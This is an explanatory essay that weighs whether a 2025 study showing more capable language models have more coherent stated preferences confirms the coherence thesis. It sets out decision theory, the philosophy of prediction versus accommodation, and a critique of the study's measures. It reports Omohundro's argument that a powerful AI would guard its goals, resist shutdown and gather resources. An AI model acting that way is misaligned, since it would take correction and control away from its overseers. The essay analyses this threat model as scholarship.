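# Did the 2025 finding that larger language models have more coherent preferences confirm an earlier prediction?

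## What was found in 2025, and which prediction is it said to confirm?

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that more capable large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have more coherent preferences. They asked 23 models a long series of questions about which of two states of the world they would prefer. They compared the answers with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. Models with higher scores tended to contradict themselves less often. Their answers also fitted a single scale of value better, and their choices among gambles came closer to the standard rule for rational choice under uncertainty.

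The result resembles the coherence thesis, a prediction some in AI safety have made since about 2007. It holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility. Roughly, this means they will act as if they gave every outcome a number and always chose the action with the best average score. The thesis matters largely because of what its supporters infer from it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that even a chess-playing robot, once it was powerful enough, would guard its goals against change, resist shutdown and gather resources, because these would help it win more chess games.

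Some readers of the 2025 study took its trend as a sign that the coherence thesis was on the right track, but the thesis's supporters may have noticed the fit only after seeing the result. Mazeika and colleagues called their finding surprising. They presented it mainly as a challenge to a different view, that language models are passive tools with no goals or values of their own. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* describes that view as the common one.

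### Preferences, utility and gambles

The argument and the study both use terms from decision theory, the formal study of choice. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a machine. An agent has a preference when it ranks one outcome above another, such as receiving $5,000 above receiving a pet parrot. Researchers can ask an agent what it prefers, which gives them a stated preference, or watch what it does when it has to act on the choice, which gives them a revealed preference. The 2025 study mostly measured stated preferences.

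Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers $5,000 to the parrot, and the parrot to a coffee mug, should also prefer $5,000 to the mug. An agent that has the first two preferences but prefers the mug to the $5,000 has a preference cycle.

Completeness is the condition that, for every two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone might be torn between a career in law and a career in music. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 on the lawyer's salary would make them prefer law. For many people it would not, so they neither prefer one career nor are exactly indifferent, and their preferences are incomplete.

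A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, such as 10 for the $5,000, 4 for the parrot and 1 for the mug. For a finite list of outcomes, an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive always has such a function. If the preferences contain a cycle, no such function exists, because the number for each outcome in the cycle would have to be greater than itself. When the outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 10, 9 and 1 describe the same ranking as 10, 4 and 1.

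The spacing starts to matter with lotteries. A lottery is a gamble that gives each of several outcomes a probability, such as a 50% chance of $5,000 and a 50% chance of the mug. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

With scores of 10, 4 and 1, the gamble has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. This is more than the parrot's 4, so an expected-utility maximizer gives up the parrot and gambles. With scores of 10, 9 and 1, the ranking is the same but the maximizer keeps the parrot. Choices among gambles therefore show how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, which a ranking alone does not.

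The discussion switches between a weaker and a stronger sense of "coherent." Mazeika and colleagues use the word for preferences that are complete and transitive, and they test separately whether a model values lotteries at their expected utility. The coherence argument concerns the stronger sense, which requires all three properties. Neither sense limits what an agent may want. Someone who consistently ranks a coffee mug above $5,000 is as coherent as anyone else. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper that cites the 2025 result, likewise points out that an AI model can satisfy the axioms of rational choice and still pursue misaligned objectives, meaning ones at odds with what people want from it.

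### What inconsistency costs

The usual argument against having a preference cycle is the money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent of money while giving it what it wants at every step. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $100.

| The agent holds | The offer | Why it accepts | Money left |
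|---|---|---|---|
| A | C for A, plus $1 | It prefers C to A | $99 |
| C | B for C, plus $1 | It prefers B to C | $98 |
| B | A for B, plus $1 | It prefers A to B | $97 |

The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer. If it had refused all three offers, it would have A and $100. Its trading was a dominated strategy, which means it left the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another strategy it could have chosen. The example assumes that the agent cares about money, that each preference is worth at least a dollar to it, and that it decides on each offer without looking ahead to the next.

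An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even without a trader to exploit it. In Omohundro's example, the agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it drives in circles and wastes time and fuel. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a similar example in which an agent loses money by trading pizza toppings. The essay notes that three toppings can be ranked consistently in six ways without ties. Any of these rankings would have prevented the loss, so the example doesn't favor a particular taste.

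Cycles are the easy case. The argument for expected utility also has to show that inconsistent choices among gambles are costly, and for this the essay uses a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference means U($1m) is greater than 0.9 × U($5m). The second means 0.5 × U($1m) is less than 0.45 × U($5m), and doubling both sides gives U($1m) less than 0.9 × U($5m), which contradicts the first.

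The contradictory preferences can also lose the player money. In one example, a coin toss gives the player nothing on heads and, on tails, either the certain million or the 90% chance of five, depending on a switch. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the player faces a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, prefers the second, and pays a penny to flip the switch. If the coin comes up tails, the player now prefers the certain million to the 90% chance of five, and pays another penny to flip the switch back. The player has then lost two cents, and the switch is where it started. On heads, the player would have lost one cent, so leaving the switch alone would have been better either way. The essay describes demonstrations like this one as intuitive arguments, not proofs, and cites harder mathematics, such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, for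 the general result.

### The coherence argument

The coherence argument turns these examples into a forecast about machines. It has three steps:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences is open to losses that it could have avoided.
2. Advanced agents will not accept avoidable losses.
3. Advanced agents will therefore look like expected-utility maximizers.

Omohundro made an early version of the prediction in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). He argued that an agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit", and that systems that can improve themselves will therefore try to become as close to rational agents as possible, since that makes them most efficient. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, his paper from the same year, describes self-improving systems as converging on an architecture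 that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

The claim that inconsistency leads to avoidable losses rests on mathematics, and philosophers dispute how much the mathematics proves. EJT's *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem establishes the claim. The claim that advanced agents will avoid such losses is a guess about how AI systems develop, and its supporters have offered several mechanisms. Omohundro's 2008 lecture argues that outside pressure, such as business competition or natural selection, acts only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for every possible weakness and remove those that are easy enough to fix. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds mechanisms that don't require self-rewriting. Programmers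 may notice their system wasting money on circular taxi rides and correct it, or training by reward may weaken the wasteful habit without anyone thinking about rationality. These additions matter for language models because the models in the 2025 study got their dispositions from training, not from rewriting their own code.

The strength of such mechanisms is unknown. Katja Grace, in an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, treats the argument as describing an incentive: an incoherent system, or its makers, can gain from making it more coherent. But an incentive may not be enough to make a system coherent. Humans have had this one for a very long time, and they still make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), concludes that there is "non-zero pressure"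 toward coherence and rejects the idea that advanced AI must be coherent. This claim is much weaker than Omohundro's claim of convergence, and easier to defend.

The argument's conclusion is about outward behavior. Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, an observer will find that he took the options costing less than some amount per life, perhaps $500,000, and turned down those costing more, apart from an occasional option too large for the remaining budget. He need not have any such figure in mind, and might be horrified to hear it. An advanced AI could likewise act as if it had a utility function without storing one anywhere. Arbital weakens the conclusion further, since no real machine has the computing power for perfect consistency. It predicts that people will be unable to name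 in advance any large inconsistency in an advanced agent's behavior, because the agent can also find and remove any that a person can easily foresee. An agent could meet that standard and still have plenty of small inconsistencies.

### Three claims of rising detail

People who say that the 2025 study confirmed the prediction may have any of three claims in mind:

- The coherence thesis: some future AI systems, once sufficiently advanced, will be coherent.
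- The gradient claim: coherence rises with capability, so that more capable AI systems tend to be more coherent than less capable ones, well before any of them is advanced in the thesis's sense.
- The scale trend: the stated preferences of language models in particular become more coherent as the models grow.

The three claims differ in which results would count against them. If the 2025 study had found preference cycles in 10% of cases for every model, large and small, that would have counted against the gradient claim but not the coherence thesis, since supporters of the thesis could say that none of the models was advanced enough yet. If cycles had become rarer with capability in game-playing programs and robots but not in chatbots, the predicted scale trend would have been wrong, but supporters of the gradient claim could have treated chatbots as an exception to a general tendency.

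The dispute over the 2025 result is largely about which of these claims was on record before it. The coherence thesis clearly was, since it appears in Omohundro's talks of 2007 and 2008. It is harder to establish whether the gradient claim was. Arbital's entry describes "a path from incoherent non-advanced agents to coherent advanced agents" as they undergo more optimization, which gives at least the direction of the change. But it gives no rate, and it leaves open whether the improvement is steady or arrives late and all at once.

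The scale trend is the most contested. Omohundro said in 2008 that the same pressures would act on AI systems whether they were built from neural nets, theorem provers or anything else. Language models are neural nets, so a supporter can fairly say that the argument covered them from the start. But in the same passage he defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal, and his forecast applies to such systems once they are "sufficiently powerful". Applying it to a 2024 chatbot that picks "A" or "B" in a questionnaire requires assuming that the chatbot's answers express something like goals, that training punishes inconsistency in those answers, and that the effect should already show at its level of ability.

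## What separates a confirmed prediction from an explanation fitted afterward?

Applying the coherence argument to a chatbot requires extra premises. If supporters stated those premises before the 2025 study, the study could test a prediction. Adding them afterward to make the argument fit is what philosophers of science call accommodation, which means fitting a theory, or its interpretation, to evidence already known. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1840s about how much the difference between prediction and accommodation matters.

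A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), shows why many people think it matters that a prediction came first. One person watches 99 coin tosses that follow no obvious pattern, recites the results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists are identical, but the second person is far more believable about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so that person probably has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

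Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Both people now say that the alternation will continue, and they are about equally believable because anyone can see the pattern. The early date of a prediction therefore seems to matter as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. Much of the later debate is about what the early date is a sign of.

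### Predictions that could have failed

Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, argued that a success should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory people would have expected a different result. He traced this view to Vienna in 1919, where he worked with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described a child's case to Adler, who analyzed it easily without having seen the child. Popper could not think of any behavior the theory would fail to fit. For example, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save the child may need to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. The theory fits both men, so neither man's behavior supports it.

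Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implies that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun appear slightly out of place. Astronomers tested this during the 1919 eclipse, when they could photograph such stars. Photographs that showed no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper added in a footnote that older physics, on one assumption about light, could yield about half the effect. Predicting the size of the shift, 1.75 arcseconds, was therefore riskier than predicting its direction. By the same reasoning, a forecast that coherence will rise with capability is less risky than a forecast of how fast it will rise.

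Popper also described two ways people avoid the risk of refutation. Soothsayers make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail, and supporters of a refuted theory add an extra assumption to rescue it. The coherence thesis can be criticized as vague. A 2025 finding that coherence did not rise with model size would not have refuted it, so by Popper's rule the finding that coherence did rise gives it little support. The gradient claim was at more risk of being refuted, so it could gain more support from the result.

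In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Imre Lakatos described a test as a contest between an experiment and at least two rival theories. He valued novel facts, which he defined as those that the rival theory makes improbable or rules out. In his example, someone who sees one white swan and proposes that all swans are white makes no progress by finding another white swan.

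Lakatos let theorists rescue a theory with added assumptions if each amended version predicted a further unexpected fact and some of these predictions came true. He called a series of amendments progressive if it met this condition and degenerating if it did not. Suppose a supporter of the earlier prediction explains the 2025 trend by adding that training penalizes inconsistent answers. By Lakatos's standard, the supporter must then make a further prediction, perhaps that models with more of this training will be more coherent than equally capable models with less.

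### Old facts that still count

A rule that only new facts count as support gives odd results when applied to history. Lakatos conceded, in a paper with Elie Zahar, that on his original definition Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, had no novel fact supporting it until 1616, when observations of the phases of Venus confirmed it.

Mercury's orbit is the standard example of old evidence that counted in favor of a new theory. The point of the orbit closest to the sun moves around the sun slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Urbain Leverrier calculated the discrepancy in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory explained it. Clark Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, reports that other physicists found this argument enormously forceful. He thinks the British would probably not have mounted their eclipse expedition without it.

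Zahar proposed asking whether the theorist used a fact to build the theory, regardless of when the fact was discovered. Evidence that was not used this way has use-novelty. According to Lakatos, Mercury's orbit had no role in Einstein's original design of general relativity, so the correct result was an unintended by-product. But MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* notes that Einstein had already done the same calculation, with Michele Besso, for earlier versions of the theory. Einstein may not have built the theory around Mercury, but he had checked drafts of it against Mercury's orbit, and a bad result could have given him a reason to revise them.

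Use-novelty also seems to make support depend on how a particular scientist arrived at a theory. If two scientists reach the same theory and only one of them used a certain fact to get there, the fact would support the theory only for the other. John Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, credits this objection to Alan Musgrave. Worrall answers it by looking at the structure of the theory and asking whether a theorist would need the fact to construct it.

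His main example is the nineteenth-century theory that light is a wave. The theory does not give the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, so the wavelength is a free parameter, a quantity that scientists have to fill in from data. They can do so by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bands, or fringes, that appear on a screen:

λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance from the slits to the screen, and X is the distance from the central fringe to the next one. If light is a wave, the measurement is excellent evidence for a particular wavelength. But it does little to show that light is a wave, since a different X would have given a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation, because the evidence supports that wavelength only for people who already have reason to accept the general theory.

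The same analysis explains what is wrong with one defense of creationism. Someone who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC, much as it now is, can say that God put fossil-like patterns in the rocks. This version of creationism fits the fossil record perfectly, but its defender has copied the details from the rocks and would have copied any others just as easily. Astronomers had also known since antiquity that planets sometimes appear to move backward, but in Copernicus's theory these reversals follow directly from the idea that the Earth is itself a planet that passes, and is passed by, the others. Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy needed extra circles to produce the reversals, and the circles had to be adjusted to fit the observations.

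In the coherence thesis, "sufficiently advanced" works much like a free parameter. A supporter could have set the required level above the models of 2024 if the 2025 study had found no trend, and can set it lower now that the study has found one. Used this way, the result helps people who already believe the thesis locate where coherence begins, but gives doubters little reason to believe it. Omohundro could not have fitted a 2007 argument to the answers of 2024 chatbots, so only the premises that connect the thesis to the result could have been fitted afterward.

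### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger in accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is overfitting. Measurements contain errors, and a curve that passes through every point on a graph reproduces those errors along with the pattern, so it predicts new points badly. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. To an outsider who knows nothing else, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

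An outsider who can examine both theories may not need this evidence. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit and its simplicity:

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, so a flexible model has to fit much better to get the same score. If the outsider can compute this score for both Penny's theory and Annie's, the outsider learns nothing more from knowing who predicted what.

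The coherence argument is verbal, so nobody can compute such a score for it, but its optional premises make it similarly flexible. A supporter who is free to decide after seeing a result whether a chatbot's answers count as expressing goals can accommodate almost any result.

Deborah Mayo emphasizes the severity of the test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some hypotheses built from the data meet this standard. A teacher who calculates her students' average score on the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, bases her hypothesis about the average entirely on their scores, but it could hardly fit those scores if it were false.

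Mayo makes a similar point about the 1919 eclipse. One set of images, taken at Sobral in Brazil, seemed to refute Einstein, and astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. This explanation came after the result, but Mayo thinks the evidence for it was good enough. In *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* (2003), Hudson uses the same case to defend use-novelty and sees historical grounds for doubting that the images were unreliable.

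Mayo's standard does rule out searching through many comparisons for a positive result. One study compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance. Trying many measures of coherence and reporting only those that rose with capability would be a weak test for the same reason.

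### Whether the date matters at all

Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Whewell and Kuhn among the thinkers who gave extra weight to evidence discovered after a theory was proposed, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who did not. Mill wrote that successful predictions were suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar". Keynes argued that they seem impressive because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. On his account, that other reason strengthens the hypothesis, and a mere guess gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

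Colin Howson supported this position with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and infers that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the sample. The hypothesis comes from the data, which also support it well. Worrall could reply that this is conditional confirmation again, since everyone already accepts that the urn contains tickets in a fixed proportion.

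For Howson, what matters is how probable a hypothesis was on other grounds and how strongly the evidence favors it. Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form, for a hypothesis H and evidence E, it reads:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. This formula has no term for when the hypothesis was proposed.

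Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50% probability, and the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true. If the evidence has a 20% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, and observing the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability to 80%. If that 20% chance is instead 60%, the ratio is about 1.33, and the probability rises only to about 57%. The hypothesis fits the evidence equally well in both cases, but the evidence supports it more in the first because it would have been more surprising if the hypothesis were false. Popper and Lakatos also cared about this kind of surprise. Judging how strongly the 2025 trend supports the coherence thesis therefore requires estimating how likely the trend was if the thesis is false.

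Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule has trouble with evidence people already know, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Once people know that something happened, they give it a probability of 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the odds do not change. By this reasoning, Mercury's orbit could not have supported Einstein's theory in 1915, because it was already known. Howson's remedy is to use the probability a person would have given the evidence if they had not known it. This is easy for a coin toss, since people can recall what they expected beforehand, but it is not obvious when people came to know the evidence about Mercury. Leverrier's calculation might have contained a mathematical error, and so might Simon Newcomb's, from around 1890. Eric Doolittle obtained almost the same value as Newcomb by a different method only in 1912.

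The 2025 trend raises the same difficulty, because anyone who now estimates how likely it was already knows it happened. According to Peter Lipton's work on "fudging", scientists who adjust a theory to fit a result may find the adjustment more natural than their colleagues do, which suggests that such estimates will be too generous. Forecasts from before 2025 can't have this fault. So even someone who agrees with Keynes that a date adds nothing to a theory has a reason to look for dated forecasts, as evidence of what the theory implied before anyone knew the result.

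### Four tests for the 2025 trend

Four questions follow from these accounts:

1. Was the forecast on record before the result?
2. Does the forecast follow from the theory, with any auxiliary assumptions stated beforehand?
3. Did rival views expect something else?
4. Did the researchers choose the measurement without an eye to the theory?

Maher gives the best reason to ask for an advance record, that successful forecasts reveal a reliable method. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and he treats Maher's account as a less well-formulated version of his own. If nobody wrote down before 2025 that larger models would have more coherent preferences, Maher would have no successful forecast from which to infer a reliable method, but Worrall would still count the trend in favor of the coherence argument,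 as long as it follows from that argument without premises adjusted to fit.

The demand that premises be stated beforehand comes mainly from Popper, who distrusted ones added later to rescue a theory. Worrall defends a weaker version and objects only to premises that had to be inferred from the result. Howson would ignore the date and ask how plausible the premises are, so he could accept one that someone thought of in March 2025 if there were good separate evidence for it. But a theory plus three premises can't be more probable than the theory alone. If the premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the combination is only about a third as probable as the theory (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

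According to Lakatos, Popper and Bayes' rule, whether a result confirms a theory depends partly on what rival views predict. Musgrave held further that a result confirms a theory only if the theory's most plausible rival does not also entail it. Worrall thinks this is too strict. Newton's and Einstein's theories both account for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis, and he says the drift supports both without favoring either. The verdict also depends on which rival is chosen. Mazeika and colleagues compare their result with the view that language models are passive tools, which predicts no coherent values. A skeptic may instead hold that better models answer all kinds of questions more consistently. If that view also implies the trend, the trend would not confirm the coherence thesis by Musgrave's standard, though by Worrall's it may support both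 views without favoring either.

The question about measurement draws on Mayo's warning against fishing for results. Dellsén adds that researchers are less likely to have manipulated data to suit a theory if the data came first. Popper would object to the question as it stands. He thought every genuine test is an attempt to refute a theory, so testers must have the theory in mind, as the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse did. Mazeika and colleagues had at least decision theory in mind, since they checked for properties it defines. Popper would not hold this against them if their measurements could have come out the other way. Mayo would also ask how likely those measurements were to show a rising trend if the coherence thesis were false.

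## How was preference coherence measured, and how strong is the trend?

In the 2025 study, Mazeika and colleagues started with a list of 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some are gifts, such as a kayak, or chores, such as spending six hours helping an author edit a novel. Others are world events, such as an asteroid impact or a 10% fall in global poverty, and a few concern AI, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. The researchers showed a language model two descriptions at a time, labeled A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter.

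The researchers put each question to the model 20 times, ten times in each order, so that each outcome appeared equally often as option A. They set the temperature to 1.0, at which a model gives each answer as often as its own probabilities imply, whereas at 0 it always gives the most probable one. They used the share of the 20 answers favoring an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it. For example, a model that picks the kayak over a horse 16 times out of 20 is counted as preferring the kayak with 80% probability. Each answer was sampled independently, so the model could not see its earlier answers and try to match them.

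Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would have taken about 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total, and chose them adaptively. They started with random pairs, with each outcome in two of them, and estimated a utility for every outcome. In each later round they added up to 500 new pairs, favoring outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and then updated the estimates. Choosing between a kayak and a horse helps to estimate the utility of both, whereas almost any estimate would predict the choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact. The researchers report that this method gave more accurate results than the same number of random pairs.

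### Fitting a utility function

A model whose answers vary from one sample to the next cannot match an ordinary utility function exactly, since such a function allows only one answer to each question. The study therefore used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². Each answer then works like a contest in which both outcomes get a random draw from their own curves and the higher draw wins. The probability that x beats y is:

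P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability: 50% for a distance of 0, about 84% for 1 and about 98% for 2. Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1.2, a coffee mug has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the means is 1.0. Dividing it by the square root of 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 1.0, gives a distance of 1, so the kayak should be chosen over the mug about 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the same means would give only about 69%.

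A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. In a Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean always has a better than even chance of being chosen, so the predicted majority choices cannot form a cycle. If a language model's answers contain cycles, even the best fit will mispredict some of those answers. A good fit is therefore evidence that the answers follow a single ranking.

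The fit estimates 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, from only 8,965 pairs, so it could overfit. To check for this, the researchers tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of the fit. They also found that the method does not produce coherent preferences from random answers. When they ran it on a simulated respondent that chose A or B by coin flip, the fitted utilities predicted the left-out choices with 50.3% accuracy, which is no better than chance.

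### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

Mazeika and colleagues compare the coin flipper with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI and one of the most capable in their sample:

| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Probability of a preference cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |
| Accuracy on left-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |

Average confidence measures decisiveness. A pair whose answers split 90–10 counts as 90%, and an even split counts as 50%. The coin flipper scores above 50% because 20 flips usually don't split exactly ten and ten. The researchers use this measure as a proxy for completeness but acknowledge that decisiveness alone does not show whether preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". A respondent with a firm but arbitrary answer for every pair would score 100% and still have many cycles.

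To measure transitivity, the researchers took random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences among them formed a cycle. They write that the probability drops below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o's figure is 2.5%, although it has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models in another of the paper's plots. The claim can therefore apply only to some of the strongest models.

The paper refers readers to an appendix for details of how it sampled these sets, but the appendix does not contain them. This makes the coin flipper's 33% hard to interpret. Three outcomes form three pairs, so if there are no ties, there are eight possible combinations of preferences. Two of the eight are cycles, so coin flips should produce cycles 25% of the time. How the researchers counted ties may explain the difference.

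GPT-4o's 92% accuracy is far above chance, but a model could reach it with a fairly coarse ranking. For example, a model could sort the 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, always prefer the higher tier, and answer arbitrarily within a tier. Two random outcomes fall into different tiers about five times in six, and the fitted utilities predict all of those choices. They also predict half of the remaining choices by luck, for a total of about 92%. A cycle can arise only if all three outcomes come from the same tier, which happens one time in 36, and then only a quarter of the time, so the cycle probability is about 0.7%. With only two tiers, the accuracy would be 75% and the cycle probability about 6%. Better scores in more capable models may therefore partly reflect finer sorting of the outcomes, rather than the removal of contradictions from a detailed ranking.

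The adaptive choice of pairs also affects these numbers. The researchers measured accuracy on random pairs, many of which are easy, like the kayak and the asteroid, but they averaged confidence over the pairs in their preference graph, which the adaptive method fills with close calls. This probably makes capable models look less decisive than they would on random pairs. The effect should be smaller for a model that answers almost at random, because its estimated utilities are mostly noise and can't be used to find close calls. The adaptive method therefore more likely weakened the trend in decisiveness than created it.

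The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models. When a language model reads a description, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the fitted mean and variance of each outcome's utility. They checked how well the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices. For Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, the probe did little better than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has about 70 billion, it came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the answers. Predictions also improved in the later layers of the network.

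This result suggests that larger models contain easily extracted information about how desirable an outcome is. It does not show that they use this information when they choose, and a probe might succeed by detecting something simpler, such as whether a description sounds pleasant. The probe result also partly repeats the result about fit, because if a small model's answers are close to random, its fitted utilities are mostly noise and no probe could predict them well.

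### How strong are the correlations?

The trend itself is a set of correlations across models. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the points on a plot fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The values changed somewhat between the first version of the preprint and the version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference:

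| Correlation of MMLU score with | First preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the utility function | −0.767 (prediction loss) | 0.756 (accuracy) |
| Average confidence | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| Logarithm of cycle probability | −0.787 | −0.787 |

The minus signs in the table indicate greater coherence, since loss and cycles should both fall as models improve. The most important change is in the first row. The first preprint measured fit by cross-entropy loss, a penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from the observed ones. This loss is also lower for more decisive models. If a model split its answers 50–50 on every pair, the loss would be about 0.69 even if the fitted utilities predicted every split perfectly. In a revision dated 19 February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the loss with accuracy on left-out pairs, which depends less on how decisive a model is. The correlation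 stayed almost the same size, so the trend in fit does not seem to be a by-product of the first measure.

These correlations are strong but leave much of the variation unexplained. In the NeurIPS version, a linear relationship with MMLU score accounts for about 57% of the variation in fit, 62% in cycles and 76% in confidence (the squared correlations), so models with similar scores can differ considerably in coherence. The sample is also small. If the 23 models were independent, a correlation of 0.756 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.89. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models share training data and methods. A correlation of zero is still very unlikely, so the trend is real within this sample, but its strength is uncertain.

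### What else changes with the MMLU score

Mazeika and colleagues describe coherence as emerging "with scale", which in AI usually refers to the size of a model or the amount of computing power used to train it, but their plots have MMLU accuracy on the horizontal axis. Scale and MMLU accuracy often rise together, but not always. The paper ranks Llama 2 13B below Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B by MMLU score, and the Qwen model has about a ninth as many parameters and came out more than a year later.

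Models with higher MMLU scores tend to be larger, but they also tend to be newer, with better training data and more elaborate post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. All the models on the paper's list are chat models, so they can't be compared with models that haven't gone through this stage. MMLU also consists of multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and a model that handles this format badly could score poorly on both MMLU and preference coherence for that reason alone.

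A comparison within one family would separate some of these factors. The sample includes seven Qwen2.5 models of the same generation, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. If coherence rose steadily across those seven, newer training methods could not explain the rise. But the paper's main correlations pool all the families. The pooled trend supports the gradient claim as a description, since MMLU is a reasonable measure of capability, but it cannot show which of the changes made the models more coherent.

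It is also not entirely clear which models the plots include. The main text counts 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. The appendix lists 28 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones, and describes the list as covering "most experiments". The plot that ranks 21 models by MMLU score includes 18 open-weight models, so these are probably the ones counted in the main text. It omits ten from the appendix list: all seven models from the older Qwen1.5 family, two OLMo 2 models and Llama 2 70B.

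The omission may have an innocent explanation. Running more models may have cost too much, or the researchers may have added some of them only for particular experiments. But Qwen1.5 would have been useful because it is a second series of models in a range of sizes from the same company, one generation earlier. Comparing models of the same size in the two series could have shown how much newer training adds to coherence.

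### Position bias and the averaging of option order

Language models often favor an option because of its position or letter (position bias), so the study asked every question in both orders. If a model always answers A, it picks the kayak ten times when the kayak is listed first and the horse ten times in the other order. Averaging the two orders gives an even split, which the Thurstonian model treats as a near tie.

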